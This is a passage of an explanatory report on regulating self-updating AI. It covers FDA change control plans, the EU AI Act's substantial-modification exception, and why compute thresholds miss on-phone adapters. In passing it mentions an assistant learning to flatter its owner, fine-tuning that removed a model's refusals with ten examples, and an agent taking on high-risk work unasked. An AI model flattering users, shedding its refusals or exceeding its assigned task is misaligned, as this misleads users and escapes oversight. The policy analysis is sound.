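### A monitor with fewer false alarms

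One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an intensive care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain its model on more data to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, false alarms must fall significantly, and sensitivity (the share of unstable episodes the monitor detects) must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's.

The FDA uses letters in place of numbers, so suppose the original sensitivity is exactly 90 per cent and the margin is 3 points. The manufacturer then has to show that the new version's sensitivity is above 87 per cent. If the new version detects 179 of 200 unstable episodes, its measured sensitivity is 89.5 per cent, but the lower 95 per cent limit on its true sensitivity is about

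0.895 − 1.645 × √(0.895 × 0.105 / 200) = 0.859

The true figure could therefore be as low as 86 per cent, so the update fails. If the new version detects 895 of 1,000 episodes, the measured sensitivity is the same but the lower limit rises to 87.9 per cent, and the update passes. If false alarms have also fallen significantly, the manufacturer can release the update, change the label and inform users without applying to the FDA again.

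Comparing each update with the original device guards against bio-creep. The FDA also recommends a comparison with the last modified version.

In a second scenario, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it starts. That could save lives, but the plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer needs new permission before it can sell the monitor for this purpose.

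### Automatic updates and local changes

The FDA asks manufacturers to state whether software will make each change automatically or a person will be involved. It is willing to consider plans for automatic updates, but says they are more complex to assess. It suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries on what automatic updates can change and discuss them with the agency before they apply for approval.

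The manufacturer must also state in the plan whether a change will be the same on every device or differ between hospitals or patients. It must explain which local conditions justify any local changes, and estimate how often updates will happen, which could range from less than once a year to continuously.

Another FDA example is software that recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer retrains the model for patients with a particular condition, to suit the hospitals that treat them. It checks the new recommendations against patients' outcomes and installs the update only at those hospitals. In a variant of the example, the manufacturer has to judge correctness by a different standard from the one in its protocol, so it needs new permission even though its plan included the change.

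A medical device that trained a personal adapter overnight would update both automatically and locally. None of the guidance's six examples involves a device that retrains itself. In principle, a plan could cover such a device by describing the training procedure, its limits and an update gate. The FDA would then approve a procedure without seeing the models it produces, so the gate would have to test each update, as the manufacturer's own testers do in the ventilator example.

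### Few plans, and mostly locked devices

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found such plans for 43, or 5.4 per cent, of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Only 72 per cent of the plans had public information on all four elements the researchers looked for, including how users would learn of changes.

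*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a higher share for 2024 alone, when 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7 per cent, had plans. The two counts are hard to reconcile, because if all 28 were among the 43, only 15 plans would be left for the other 626 devices. The studies may have used different lists of devices or identified plans differently, but both found that most devices don't have one.

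A device with a plan doesn't necessarily learn by itself. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) says that AI devices on the market are "generally locked" after authorisation, so few, if any, learn continuously. Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a form of lung scarring, is one example of a device updated under a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the update had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. The developers tested it on patients whose data they hadn't used for training and compared its results for subgroups of patients with the previous version's. A single update to a locked device, like this one, is far easier to supervise than nightly training.

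A medical assistant based on a personal language model would have even less precedent. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that the FDA had authorised any generative AI device by June 2026. Many health apps fall outside the FDA's powers because US law excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. This might well exclude the campus health assistant that told students whether they had been moving enough.

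Monitoring after approval is weak even for locked devices. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues cite a review of 943 adverse events involving AI devices in the FDA's database. The database records individual incidents, so a gradual decline in accuracy appears only if it leads to an incident. If a device slowly got worse as it learned, the decline could go unnoticed for the same reason.

### The EU AI Act and systems that keep learning

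The *EU AI Act* (2024) covers far more than medicine, but its strictest rules apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI in products that already need an independent safety assessment, such as many medical devices, and AI used for certain purposes in areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement. The provider, meaning the company or person that develops a system and supplies it under its own name, must show, in a conformity assessment, that the system meets requirements such as accuracy, risk management and human oversight.

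A substantial modification is a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its intended purpose. The modified system counts as new and needs another assessment.

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning. Under Recital 128, changes to such a system are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and the conformity assessment covered them. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) adds that the changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

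Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and learns from each month's applications. The software's assessment allows the error rates for men and women to differ by up to 3 percentage points. If the difference grows from 1 point to 2, the exception covers the change. If it grows to 6, the change is outside the assessment, even though nobody altered the software deliberately.

Article 15 also requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. Providers must mitigate any loops that remain. For example, if the hiring software ranks women too low, the employer hires fewer of them, and the next month's data seem to confirm the ranking. A phone assistant that learns to flatter its owner from the replies she approves involves the same kind of loop, but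 Article 15 doesn't apply because drafting messages to friends isn't a high-risk purpose.

The European exception resembles the American plans but is much less detailed. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider must define future changes. Medical device makers must also comply with the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, which has no direct equivalent of the Act's concept of substantial modification.

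In May 2026, EU legislators reached a political agreement on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that postpones the high-risk rules to fixed dates in late 2027 or 2028. The package still awaited formal adoption when CERRE published its report in June. By then, the Commission had published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, but was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

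### Where is the line between an update and a new system?

CERRE is a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. Both contributed support or comments to the series that includes this report, though its author takes sole responsibility for the conclusions. The report describes several cases that the Act leaves unclear:

- An employer regularly retrains a hiring tool on the latest twelve months of applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but accuracy may shift between demographic groups.
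- The employer changes how the tool weighs different qualifications, using settings that the vendor provides. No training takes place, but different people get interviews.
- The vendor replaces the language model inside the tool with a newer one, which makes its predictions significantly more or less accurate.

Systems that depend on one another are harder still to regulate. In a hypothetical hospital, one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another monitors patients afterwards, using that estimate to set its alarm threshold. The maker of the first system retrains it on newer data, as its plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But the second system's maker tested it with the old risk scores, so its alarms may now be less reliable even though it hasn't changed. The combination may be less safe, although neither system has clearly undergone a substantial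 modification.

The same could happen on a phone if a personal model's outputs fed into another app, and an assessment of the adapter alone would miss the effect.

CERRE favours leaving routine updates outside the rules, because developers who feared a new assessment each time might stop improving their systems. It suggests that regulators could require periodic checks of whether a series of minor updates has added up to a substantial modification, but warns that the benefit would have to be weighed against the extra work for companies.

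### Who is responsible when an app or user makes the change?

If another company substantially modifies a high-risk system or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, it becomes the provider of the resulting system and takes on the provider's duties. The table shows how the Act would probably treat four cases.

| Change | Probable result |
|---|---|
| A hiring tool keeps learning within limits that its provider had assessed | No new assessment; the provider stays responsible |
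| A retailer adapts the tool to judge staff for promotion and adds video analysis | Substantial modification; the retailer becomes the provider |
| A company uses a general-purpose model to build a tool that ranks job applicants | The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system |
| A phone assistant trains on its owner's messages to draft texts | Not high-risk; the owner has no duties as a user |

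In the last case, an exemption for purely personal, non-professional use of AI systems covers the owner. The developer is still responsible, even though the training happens on her phone. The Act's definition of an AI system includes systems that adapt after release, so automatic training is most naturally part of the product the developer supplied. But the product isn't high-risk, so the developer has no conformity assessment to keep up to date.

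It is less clear who is responsible when someone uses a general assistant for serious work. In an example from CERRE, HR staff rank job candidates themselves but ask an assistant to summarize and compare the candidates' CVs. If this counts as a high-risk purpose, the employer could become a provider without changing any software. An assistant that can plan and use other programs might also take on such a task without being asked.

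Even when responsibility has clearly passed to someone else, the original provider may not know. CERRE finds that the Act does not directly require a company that modifies a system to notify the original provider. The original provider must normally help the new one with its assessment, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one.

### A compute threshold that a phone can't reach

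The AI Act has separate rules for providers of general-purpose AI models, which include large language models. Someone who modifies such a model can become the provider of the modified model, but their duties, such as keeping technical documentation, then cover only the modification. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Commission's guidelines set an indicative threshold for becoming a provider at one third of the computation used to train the original model.

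The iPhone run on 405 reviews shows how far a personal adapter is from this threshold. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3-3B on about 11 trillion tokens. Full training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so the original training took about

6 × 3 billion × 11 trillion ≈ 2.0 × 10²³ operations

By the earlier estimate, the phone's run on 0.64 million tokens took 7.7 × 10¹⁵. The ratio is

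7.7 × 10¹⁵ / 2.0 × 10²³ ≈ 0.00000004

or about one part in 26 million. To reach one third of the original computation, the phone would need about 8.6 million such runs. At one a week, that would take 165,000 years.

Ten million phones would together perform 7.7 × 10²² operations in their first week, which exceeds the threshold of 6.6 × 10²². But each phone modifies only its own copy of the model, so no single model comes close to the threshold.

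The threshold makes some sense for deciding who should document a model, since requiring technical documentation from every phone owner would be absurd. But it doesn't indicate whether a modified model is safe. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with most harmful requests using only ten harmful examples. Endal and colleagues report that the Commission's AI Office has acknowledged the problem of small training runs that substantially alter a model's risks.

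The threshold is only indicative, so a smaller modification can still count if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Even this test could miss an adapter that only removes a small model's refusals.

### Should the rules require more?

The main argument for stricter rules is scale. A company can install self-training software on ten million phones with no legal duty to check how the models change, and owners can't be expected to check for themselves.

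Cost is the most common objection. If every weekly update needed an assessment, no company could offer personal training, and developers might delay safety repairs along with other updates. Few manufacturers use even the FDA's plans, which are meant to save them work. Dabek and colleagues call this a missed opportunity and suspect unidentified barriers, though some manufacturers may have no changes to plan.

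Privacy is a stronger objection to inspecting individual models. A rule meant to protect phone owners could give companies or officials access to data that would otherwise stay on the phone.

The harm from most personal adapters is also likely to be small. An adapter that picks the wrong tag for a film hurts nobody, and a clumsy draft does little damage if the user reads it before sending. Someone who wants a model without refusals can train one on a laptop, so strict rules for phones would mostly burden people who weren't trying to remove refusals.

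Even for medical devices, people disagree about whether the FDA needs new legal powers to oversee AI. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, recommended that the FDA identify what new powers it needs, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress has since asked the FDA to assess whether it has enough power to monitor AI devices after release. Others argue that existing law is flexible enough.

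The objections are convincing against assessing every adapter, but much less convincing against placing requirements on the company that supplies the training software. That company could test the training procedure and build in an update gate and rollback once for all ten million phones, without collecting anyone's adapter. By the earlier estimate, the computing for a large simulation would cost only about $10,000. Staff and test design would cost much more, a serious burden for a small app developer but a minor one for a phone manufacturer.

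Regulators could also set stricter requirements for riskier products. An assistant that drafts texts might need only a reset button and a basic test, while one that advises on medication would need something close to an FDA plan. Such rules would be hard to apply to open-weight models, because the developer that published the weights may not know who is training them, and the person training them may have no product to regulate.
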